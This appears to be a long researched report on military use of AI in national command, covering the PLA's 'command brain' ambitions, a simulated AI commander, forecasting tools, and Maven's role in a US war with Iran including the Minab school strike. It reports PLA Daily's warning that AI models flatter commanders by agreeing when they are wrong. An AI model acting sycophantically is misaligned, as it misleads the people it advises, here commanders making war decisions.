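China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party rather than the state. Xi Jinping leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), so the most important military decisions go to him. Chinese officers have proposed an AI "command brain" to help direct a war. The public evidence is mostly articles, small purchases and simulations, and none of it shows such a system working at the CMC.

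### From Xi to the theatre commands

In October 2017 the Party added to its constitution the "chairman responsibility system", which gives Xi the authority to make all major military decisions, according to Wirth. The Party also cut the CMC from 11 members to seven, and the heads of the service branches lost their seats. In an operation, orders go from Xi through the joint operations command centre to a similar centre in each of the five theatre commands.

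The CMC's Joint Staff Department plans operations, organises joint training and checks whether forces are ready. It has separate bureaus for operations, intelligence and communications (Yang, 2026, *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*). Planning software for the whole PLA would probably serve this department and the command centre.

The Information Support Force, created in April 2024, runs the command networks, including a nationwide fibre-optic system. In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) expects the PLA to enter a future crisis with highly resilient and advanced command information systems. Chinese critics have worried more about the people using them. Before Xi's reforms, military journals and official media complained of "five incapables", meaning that commanders could not judge a situation, understand orders from above, make timely decisions, deploy troops properly or deal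 with surprises.

The Party also places a political commissar beside each commander, and Party committees reach down to the smallest units. Party leaders value this arrangement because it strengthens their control, but Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) warn in *Peace Disease* that it could cause disagreement and confusion in combat and discourage officers from acting quickly. Software that drafts a plan in seconds would not help a commander and a commissar resolve a disagreement faster. Wirth adds that political study takes up 20–40% of working hours, depending on a person's post.

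### Intelligentised warfare and the command brain

Chinese leaders describe military modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gives troops modern machinery, informatisation connects them through networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) explains that the PLA imagines a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomous weapons.

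China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised warfare as "visible on the horizon", but Wirth found that by 2025 it had not become an established term in military policy. The most recent official strategy documents still referred to "informationised local war".

Some of the enthusiasm comes from the hope of skipping a stage of competition with the United States. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who used to work at the CMC, called intelligentisation a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

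Another reason for using AI is to make decisions faster. An article in PLA Daily (2021), the CMC's newspaper, estimated that the time forces took to observe, decide and act fell from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to three hours in Kosovo in 1999 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. It concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience had become too slow. The shorter times are probably for strikes on targets that forces had already found, so they are a weak argument for speeding up the CMC, which may have days to decide whether to start or widen a war.

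According to Iida (2022), in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Chinese writers expect AI and human officers to make command decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Some proposals give AI a larger role. In an August 2026 journal article, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that algorithms should create optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. A second article in the same journal proposed using algorithms to help commanders process information and develop their own plans. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, describes both articles.

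*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next step after drones and other unmanned systems, but a distant one. Better simulations are supposed to prepare for it by training officers who have never fought a war and producing data for the eventual AI command system. If the simulations contain wrong assumptions about Taiwan or the United States, both the officers and the software could learn them.

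Some companies already describe their products in similar terms. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* reports that the Chinese firm U-Tenet has developed Tianji, a cloud-based "decision-making brain" for planning and intelligence analysis. The state arms maker Norinco has a system that sends out drones, tracks targets and devises strike plans. The PLA used it in an exercise, and Norinco's promotional video showed it doing almost everything except giving the command to fire. This is much stronger evidence of automation in a single strike than of a brain for the whole PLA.

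### The problems Chinese authors name

Nouwens lists political risk, bias, unreliable systems, and shortages of trustworthy data and skilled people as the main obstacles to AI-enabled command. PLA writers had raised several of these problems years earlier. An article in PLA Daily (2020) warned that several AI systems on one battlefield could interfere with each other, and that enemies could feed them poisoned data. It also warned that human supervision might weaken greatly or disappear, even in strategic decisions. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues find in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise such problems.

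In June 2026 PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper blamed how developers train models, including their use of human feedback. A sycophantic model might give a commander who already favours one landing site a persuasive case for it and little about the alternatives. The commander would still make the final decision, but with worse advice. This problem would be especially serious at the top of the PLA if officers were also afraid to disagree.

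In China, only the CMC may mobilise the armed forces. Letting software direct troops would therefore be politically risky, because it would hand over a power that the Party guards closely. But Nouwens suggests that if corruption continues among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI to get around potential disloyalty.

### What the PLA asked companies to build

Public tenders are better evidence of what the PLA wants than articles, because the PLA has to describe what it will pay for. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and an LLM, which also translated them. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

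Several requests would suit a national or theatre headquarters:

- Software to collect news, social media posts and business data, and use them to forecast social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters.
- A map-based display of major events in China and abroad.
- Planning software to help operational-level commanders respond to such events.
- A system that combines several AI models to analyse video, images, speech and text from news and government sources.
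- A control system for more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres).

The forecasting tools have a similar purpose to the one Shoigu described for the supercomputer in Moscow, and they would have the same problem of false alarms about rare events.

Probasco and colleagues concluded that the PLA values decision-support software partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. But the tenders cannot show whether the software does this well. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments. A tender may even mean that the PLA did not yet have the tool it was requesting.

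The collection also leaves out classified purchases, which probably include some of the most important command software. The study does not count requests by task, so it cannot show how much of the PLA's interest in AI concerns command. Its conclusions are also harder for outsiders to check, because the original documents are no longer online and the study does not identify them individually.

### DeepSeek in later tenders

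In 2025 some tenders began to specify models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of such tenders over six months. The PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, and at that rate would post more than four million over the same period. The DeepSeek tenders are a sign of real interest, but they are a tiny part of what the PLA buys.

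Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau identified. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computers mainly use Huawei processors and AI chips. PLA researchers like DeepSeek partly because it can run on Chinese hardware, which reduces the military's dependence on foreign suppliers. But Probasco and colleagues also found evidence that the PLA was still seeking advanced chips designed in the United States.

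Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology wrote that DeepSeek's design used about 40% less energy in training than models in the same class as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Using less energy in training does not make a model's military advice better. Many of the uses PLA researchers propose are also for drones, electronic warfare and fire control, where computers must be small, rather than for the CMC's headquarters.

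Chinese evaluators reported serious faults too. The V3 model sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Response times varied, results were hard to reproduce on overloaded networks, and some tests used too few cases to support firm conclusions. Cheung and Lau report that some trials are under way but say adoption is at an early stage.

### The virtual commander

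An AI program has held supreme command of the PLA, directing simulated forces from every branch, but only in large computer war games. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (Chen, 2024) describes this "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. A team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing designed it to copy a human commander's experience, way of thinking, personality and flaws.

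The program stayed in the laboratory because Chinese rules forbid AI from leading the armed forces. The Party reserves that power for the CMC under the principle that "the Party commands the gun". In a simulation, researchers can test a program's decisions without giving it real authority. A substitute commander could also let them run many war games without taking up a general's time.

Jia's team published the work in a peer-reviewed Chinese journal. They built a program that could command a simulated war, but this does not establish that it commands well, because they gave it supreme authority by design. To measure its skill, researchers would need to have human commanders play the same games and compare the results. Even if the program won, that would not show how it handles false reports from real units or enemy behavior that its designers did not anticipate.

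### Who has the final say

China's official position is that AI may assist but a human commander must decide. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for statements of this position, such as "the commander decides". The number of articles that explicitly gave humans the final authority or responsibility rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

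Much of that increase reflects greater coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and those linking AI to command roughly tripled. Assertions of human authority grew 3.4-fold, so they became only slightly more common relative to articles on AI and command.

Lim's method counts phrases without closely interpreting each article. PLA Daily also prints only authorised material, so it is good evidence of the PLA's official position but not of what officers believe. Still, that position has been consistent. The usual justification is that only a human can bear responsibility for a war.

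The rule is also easier to follow at headquarters than in forward units. Chen reports that forward units such as drones and robotic dogs are getting more freedom to move and fire as AI improves, while people keep command authority at headquarters.

### Fewer experienced people to use that authority

On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations into General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and General Liu Zhenli, the head of the Joint Staff Department. Their removal left Xi and Zhang Shengmin as the commission's only members. Zhang Shengmin spent his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that the PLA is therefore running out of experienced commanders while insisting that they are irreplaceable.

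The losses go far beyond two generals. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) counted 101 senior officers whom Xi had purged or might have purged since 2022. The authorities had confirmed 36 of these purges. The other 65 officers were missing or had not attended important meetings, so some may return. The 101 include the head and four deputy heads of the Joint Staff Department and two leaders of the joint operations command centre.

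Lin and colleagues also checked who held 52 key leadership posts in February 2026:

| Status | Posts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permanent holder | 11 | 21% |
| Acting or interim holder | 23 | 44% |
| Apparently vacant | 12 | 23% |
| No information | 6 | 12% |

Replacing these officers will take time. An officer usually has to serve three to five years at one grade before promotion to the next, as Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, explains in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*.

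Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli had also seen combat, as much younger officers in the border conflict with Vietnam. Zhang reportedly directed artillery fire to stop enemy troops from overrunning a headquarters, and Liu's company held off 36 attacks, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *After the Purge*. The fighting taught them little about modern missiles or AI, but it may still have helped them recognise a plan that tired, frightened troops could not carry out.

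The purges could also make the remaining officers less honest. Thomas Christensen of Columbia University argues in the CSIS collection that if Xi removed generals for doubting his readiness goals, their successors have a strong incentive to report only good news. Analysts do not know why Xi removed Zhang and Liu, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Lim argues that if a frightened officer exaggerates a brigade's readiness, a planning program that uses the report will treat the brigade as stronger than it is. The risk is greatest for tools that depend on readiness, supply and personnel reports, and lower for programs that use satellite images or sonar. At the end of 2025 the CMC issued rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", which suggests that leaders know about false reporting. Lim found no PLA Daily articles that connected political pressure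 on officers to bad data for military AI, although censorship alone could explain their absence.

### The case that the PLA will recover

Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University expects the disruption to be temporary. He argues in the CSIS collection that Xi can now promote officers who are better educated, know more about technology and have more operational experience than the people they replace. Such officers might also be better at questioning a program's advice. The PLA came out stronger from the upheaval of Xi's 2015–16 reforms, which gives Wuthnow's view some support, though those reforms removed fewer senior leaders at once.

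So far, the purges have not significantly disrupted the PLA's normal operations, according to Lin and colleagues. Chinese military activity increased overall in 2025 in the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea and near Japan. The PLA may have had more trouble with complicated tasks. In 2024 it started both of its large exercises around Taiwan within four days of the events that prompted them, but in 2025 it took 19 days and 12 days. Four exercises are too few to show whether the purges slowed the PLA, and Bonny Lin acknowledges in the CSIS collection that politics could have caused the delays.

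Even in his more favourable forecast, Wuthnow warns that the new generals may have less standing to object if Xi becomes too optimistic about a war. By August 2026, newly promoted full generals had taken charge of key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). In late October, the Party's Central Committee promoted Zhang Shengmin, still the only member of the CMC besides Xi, to the Politburo, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

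## What is AI used for in these centres in peacetime?

In peacetime, the staff of a national command centre mostly need to know what their own forces could do if called on, and whether trouble is starting somewhere. They use AI, or plan to use it, to track readiness and supplies, predict breakdowns, warn of conflict and prepare for war. Most of the public evidence is American and mainly concerns the units and offices that send figures to the centre.

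### Readiness and supplies

According to Defense One, the Maven Smart System (MSS) has replaced several older data-analysis programs, and the Pentagon is now adding simulations and data on readiness, force locations, supply chains and budgets. Much of this work is unfinished. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, told another conference in September 2026 that the department was good at tactical uses but not at connecting data on supply chains and purchasing to the rest of its data.

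The war with Iran exposed a gap in planning. Stanley said the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions. That picture would combine current stocks, expected deliveries and the rate at which a plan uses weapons. A hypothetical command with 3,000 missiles, 100 more arriving each month and a plan that fires 60 a day would run out after about 53 days, so its planners would have to change the plan or ask for more missiles. The hard part is getting a current count from every depot, ship and factory.

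### Situation reports as data

In June 2026, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) required all Marine units to file their operational situation reports through ODIN, an app inside MSS, from 7 July. Until then, each headquarters wrote a narrative report and merged it by hand with reports from the units below it. In ODIN, units enter data in fixed fields, and the app takes other data from existing databases. AI then combines the figures on personnel, equipment and supplies in a dashboard for commanders, according to a press release from the U.S. Marine Corps (2026).

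The Marine Corps said ODIN "dramatically reduces administrative workloads", but gave no figures for hours saved and made the claim two weeks before the app's release. The order also required commanders to activate their MSS licences, so part of the growth in MSS users during 2026 probably came from this rule rather than the war.

Fixed fields are easier to add up than text, but they can leave out the most important fact. If 14 of a unit's 16 trucks work, the dashboard might show 88%. A written report could add that the two broken trucks are the unit's only fuel tankers.

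Some of the old paperwork remains. Military Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026) reported that ODIN would also replace the manual process for after-action reviews. But the order still requires active units to send those reports to the training command within 30 days, and to submit their unit histories as PDFs with a signed cover page.

### Predicting breakdowns

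The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining weapons. Mechanics can wait for a part to break, replace it on a fixed schedule or try to predict when it will fail. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) gives the example of a tyre, which might be replaced every 30,000 miles or three years on a fixed schedule, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance combines sensor readings with records of earlier tyres to schedule the replacement shortly before the tyre would fail.

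Some predictive maintenance uses no AI. To build a tool that uses machine learning, engineers collect readings such as vibration and temperature from parts that later failed and from parts that did not. The model learns which patterns tend to come before a failure and estimates the risk for each part in service. When the risk passes a set level, the software alerts a mechanic to inspect or replace the part. If the level is too low, mechanics throw away good parts, and if it is too high, mechanics miss failures. A command centre needs the estimates combined into a forecast, such as how many tanker aircraft will be able to fly next month.

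The American services reported some impressive results to GAO:

- The Army credited predictive maintenance with preventing four serious aircraft accidents. On one Apache helicopter, sensors detected a gearbox fault that might have led to failure within a few hours.
- The Marine Corps reported that its amphibious assault vehicles spent 32% less time out of service after 18 months and needed 69% fewer maintenance hours. Their availability rose by only 6%.
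- The Navy estimated that replacing faulty helicopter parts early had avoided 29 emergency landings.
- Air Force officials said they had avoided 84 hours of unscheduled work on eight C-5 cargo aircraft, which saved $1.2 million. That is over $14,000 an hour, so the figure must include much more than mechanics' time.

These numbers are hard to check because once a mechanic has replaced a part, nobody can observe when it would have failed. Army officials told GAO that they lacked the data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness. A better test would compare similar aircraft with and without the tool, or inspect the removed parts for damage.

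GAO also found that, 20 years after the Pentagon's first policy on predictive maintenance, the services still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. GAO reports that seven of its 16 recommendations were still open as of January 2026. In six of those seven, it asked a service to set measures for predictive maintenance or to monitor its results.

In summer 2026, Air Force officials said that most of their AI projects for maintenance and supply were still experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). Software already helps maintain the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and the B-52 bomber should get AI maintenance tools within a year. Even correct predictions are of limited use without spare parts. Officials told GAO that the Air Force had critical shortages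 of key parts for the KC-135 and KC-46 tankers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Warning of conflict

Anomaly detection software, which flags departures from the usual pattern, raises some alerts by chance. Suppose a port averages 200 trucks a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and the software raises an alert at 260. If the counts follow a bell curve, chance will produce an alert about once in 740 days. Staff who watch 2,000 such places would get nearly three chance alerts a day, plus others caused by holidays and harmless exercises. An analyst has to look at each alert and decide whether to tell the watch officer.

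Conflict-forecasting models predict events further ahead. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) made monthly estimates of the risk that a country at peace would have deaths from armed conflict in the following month. They used over 4 million newspaper articles, which software sorted into topics such as terrorism and trade, and the history of fighting in more than 190 countries. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, calculated each country's risk from these data.

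Almost 90% of outbreaks came within two years of earlier fighting, so a model that used only conflict history did well overall. But officers have little need for software to warn them that a country that has just stopped fighting might start again. Prediction was harder for countries that had been at peace for at least ten years. Given a month that preceded an outbreak and an ordinary month in such countries, the history model ranked the first higher only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the news raised this to 79%.

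Outbreaks followed only about 3% of peaceful months. At the alarm threshold that Mueller and Rauh chose, 16% of alarms came before an outbreak. The rest, about five out of six, were false because harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones, as with the missile launchers in the earlier example. The model was still useful, because its alarms were about five times as likely to be right as alarms raised at random.

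Whether that is good enough depends on what the alarm leads to. In Mueller and Rauh's framework, acting on a warning is worthwhile if:

**risk of conflict × chance that acting prevents it × damage avoided > cost of acting**

They assumed that a conflict costs $100 billion, and that preventive action costs $1 billion and works one time in four. Acting then pays if the risk of conflict is above 1 ÷ (0.25 × 100), or 4%, close to the 4.7% threshold that worked best in their data. If action works only one time in 20, the risk has to be above 20%. By the same logic, a command centre could tolerate many false alarms if the response is to take another satellite photograph, but very few if the response is to mobilise troops.

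Other researchers have tried to predict when existing violence will get worse, which they define as deaths rising more than 30% above their recent level. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested a simple regression that used 11 measurements of recent violence but not the country where it happened. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) gave LLMs detailed conflict data from five countries and had them diagnose their own uncertainty before their final forecast. The table compares how often each event happened with how often the warnings were right. The last two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the scores in the papers.

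| Forecast | Event | How often it happened | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mueller and Rauh's model | Deaths in a country at peace, next month | about 3% | 16% |
| Nemkova's regression | Deaths rise by over 30%, next 30 days | 20% | about 30% |
| Nemkova and Indukuri's best LLM method | Deaths rise by over 30%, next 14 days | 21% | about 26% |

The LLM did only slightly better than a rule that always predicts escalation, which would be right 21% of the time. Nemkova also tested LLMs given only a country's name and a date. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries with little English-language news coverage. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from heavily covered countries, missing the five escalations that occurred there. Adding recent counts of violent events made both models worse overall. Both models date from 2024, so current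 ones may do much better, but a headquarters should still compare any new model with a simple regression before trusting it.

Forecasts of armed conflict are better at predicting where wars will happen than when they will start. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021) checked forecasts that the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) had published in 2011. For nearly 70% of the wars that took place between 2010 and 2018, the model had given a risk of at least 30%, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%, according to PRIO. These figures appear to include wars already under way, which are easier to predict. The model missed the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011 and was often wrong about when a war would start.

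More detailed maps make the problem harder. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, divided Africa and the Middle East into about 13,000 squares, and in an average month fewer than 0.4% of them had any deaths from the type of conflict they were forecasting. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) reports that VIEWS, a leading public forecasting system, predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares around the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. Only seven squares reached that level, so at most 37% of the warnings were right. The paper promotes a rival model, so this example may not be typical.

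Such forecasts could help a command centre decide which countries to study and where to update its evacuation plans, but they are too vague about dates to justify putting aircraft on alert. Neither Russia nor China has published a comparable check of its own forecasting software.

### Preparing for war with peacetime data

Many wartime tools depend on data that staff collect in peacetime. An anomaly detector needs months of ordinary traffic to learn what is normal. Planning software needs figures for how much fuel a brigade burns, which often come from exercises. An LLM that searches documents needs old plans, orders and after-action reports. Planners and intelligence officers would use the results in a crisis, when they have little time to check where a number came from.

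These peacetime data can produce misleading forecasts for war. A brigade on exercise may drive on good roads with full supplies and no enemy fire, so it could use much less fuel than in combat. An engine model trained on routine flights may underestimate wear when crews start flying several times as often. People who forecast without AI have the same problem. GAO noted that projections of F-35 costs for the 2027 financial year predated the war with Iran and might leave out the extra flying hours, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

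An LLM that drafts a plan from older ones may copy outdated assumptions, such as reliance on a port that has since closed. Simulated figures also depend on the programmers' assumptions. Staff can reduce these risks by labelling each figure as measured in combat, measured in an exercise or simulated, and by replacing peacetime figures as soon as wartime figures are available.

### When the ministry sees live figures

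A monthly report gives a commander time to correct mistakes and explain a bad number before superiors see it. A live dashboard removes most of that time. Officials can spot a shortage of spare parts within hours and send more, or ask a brigade commander why readiness fell overnight. Live figures also make it harder for a unit to hide poor maintenance by repairing its vehicles just before the monthly count and neglecting them afterwards.

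But constant measurement gives units more reason to improve the figure, even when doing so barely improves the condition it measures. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Suppose a battalion has 100 trucks, 84 of which work, and its dashboard turns green at 85%. The commander can turn it green by fixing one flat tyre, and has little reason to begin ten engine repairs that will take weeks. A unit can also count a truck as working if it starts, even if it could not drive 300 kilometres. Taking data straight from maintenance databases does not prevent this, because soldiers still decide what to enter in them.

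There is little public evidence of how often this happens on the new dashboards, but older measures show how a figure can look better than the condition it measures. Air Force repair depots set a target date before an aircraft arrives and revise it if mechanics find unexpected work. An aircraft due on day 200 might get a new date of day 260 and leave on day 255, five days early by the revised date but 55 days late by the original one. GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) found that the service's method of tracking target dates did not fully reflect delays. The extra work may have been necessary, so this is not evidence of cheating. GAO also found that delays had grown considerably since 2019 by either measure.

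From 2020 to 2023, the F-35 programme office paid the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, more than $114 million in fees meant to improve readiness, but GAO found that the fees had not worked as intended.

People are probably more tempted to adjust figures where a bad number can end their careers, which may be one reason China's leaders had to issue rules against fabricated training results. A ministry can test its figures by ordering a few randomly chosen units to move without notice and counting how many vehicles arrive.

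## What has AI done in wartime headquarters?

The largest documented use of AI in American wartime headquarters came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Staff used the Maven Smart System (MSS) to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this was ten times as many as was possible before the software existed. Ukraine and Israel have also used AI to find targets or pass them on. Nearly all of the public evidence concerns regional commands, intelligence units and troops at the front, and little of it shows how staff at a national centre such as the National Military Command Center (NMCC) used AI.

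### How much of the first day was due to software?

CSIS gives no earlier figure to compare with the 1,000 targets, so the tenfold increase is hard to check. A force can carry out only as many strikes in a day as its scarcest resource allows, whether that is approved targets, aircraft and launchers, or munitions. If a staff can prepare 100 targets a day and its aircraft can hit 400, software that lets the staff prepare 1,000 would raise the number of daily strikes from 100 to only 400. If the staff already had a list of 2,000 targets, the aircraft could hit 400 on the first day without the software.

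The United States and Israel had a list of targets before the war with Iran. The Israeli military said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). A former senior defence official told the newspaper that American planners had been preparing targets for a possible war with Iran for decades. Staff added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack.

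The pace after the first day also suggests that preparation mattered. By 11 March, US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, which works out to about 410 a day after the first day, less than half the opening rate. If software had been the main limit, the rate should have held steady or risen as staff got used to it. Commanders may also have slowed down to save munitions, or because the remaining targets were harder to hit. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

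The evidence that MSS saves staff is better. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used MSS to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Exercises are easier than war, but even if these were five times easier, the saving would still be large.

Software probably helped most with targets that nobody could list in advance, such as mobile missile launchers. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Two people familiar with MSS told the Washington Post that it had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. To measure the software's contribution, outsiders would need to know how many targets came from the old lists and how many the staff found after the war began,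 but the Pentagon has not published those figures.

The campaign struck 13,000 targets in its first month, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. A program that ranks targets cannot determine whether destroying them will end the war. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

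### What the language model did

MSS used Anthropic's Claude during the campaign, but accounts of Claude's role differ. Senior American officials said that MSS identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Their description covers the whole system, not just Claude.

The Washington Post's sources said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That number may come from confusing the targets the model suggested with all the targets American forces hit.

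Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents and MSS used the results. These accounts can be partly reconciled, because if Claude summarised a report about an arms depot, it could have helped put the depot on a list even if the coordinates came from a database. None of the accounts shows that an LLM chose a target without a person approving it, and Cooper said humans would always make the final decision.

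Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the use of AI in a strike on an Iranian school did not break the company's "red lines", according to News Times' *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'* (2026). Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A strike that a person approved would break neither rule, so Amodei's answer does not show what Claude did.

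### The school in Minab

That strike hit the primary school in Minab on the first day of the war. By 11 March, Iranian state media had reported at least 175 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Later independent counts are lower. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified victims by name and counted at least 157 deaths. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157, including 123 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

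The Pentagon had still not published its investigation by 26 November. Most of what is known about it comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters, especially at Bloomberg. Their accounts, together with satellite images and a senator's letter, suggest that the mistake survived several chances to correct it:

1. A wall separated the school from the neighbouring naval base by 2016, but American databases continued to list the site as military.
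2. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that had no link to the main intelligence database. This detail comes from Bloomberg, as summarised by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.
3. Officials kept revalidating the site as a legitimate target, according to a letter from Senator Tim Kaine (2026) to the defence secretary.
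4. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of such specialists from ten people to one.
5. On the first day of the war, MSS included the site among its recommended targets.

Albergotti's sources blame people for the strike, saying that analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, which AI might have caught. Bloomberg's sources agree that the data were wrong, but add that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. These explanations are compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and MSS then included it in a list that staff could prepare in minutes instead of hours. There is no public evidence that an AI model mistook the school for a military building, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is overstated.

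Slower work alone might not have saved the school, because about seven years of peacetime reviews had not corrected the false record. Checking recent images could have saved it. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, but it did not. The New Arab reported that officials ignored alerts about old intelligence, though those alerts may have come from a different program.

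Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it. After the strike, Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to MSS, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. But it cannot correct the military's official databases, so an analyst who gets a warning still has to make sure that someone changes the record, the step that failed in 2019.

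The military also seems to have been slow to study the strike. CNN's sources said in a report republished by Egypt Independent that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the final stage of its damage assessment, which the agency almost always carries out. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. He added that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

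The Minab strike alone cannot show whether AI raises or lowers civilian harm overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI targeting there. The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase, but the finding does not support the hope that AI would reduce harm.

### Transportation Command's small applications

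US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo for all the other commands and brings wounded soldiers home. By 2025 it had started using the Maven Smart System (MSS) to get a better view of the regions where it operates. General Randall Reed, its commander, had pushed for the software, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025).

When the war with Iran began, US Transportation Command (Transcom) moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building into its operations centre for the first time. Operators brought them problems, and the technical staff had to produce a basic working tool within 24 hours, then improve it as people used it. They built about 33 applications in two weeks, according to Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, cited in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*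 (Vincent, 2026).

The first tool helped the command's political adviser, who had to deal with a large number of State Department cables. Some reported that countries had restricted the use of their airspace or bases. The tool read all the cables, summarised those likely to affect transport and answered questions about them. This could save hours of reading, but if the tool left out a cable reporting that a country had closed its airspace, planners might send a cargo aircraft on a route it could no longer use.

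The second tool used data on aircraft movements and cargo to summarise the previous 24 hours for Reed each morning, including how many movements were late. Samuelson said it took about 15 seconds to do a job that used to take four or five people hours. Staff can check some of its answers fairly easily, such as the number of late flights, by counting them in a database, but it is harder to check whether the summary left out the most important delay.

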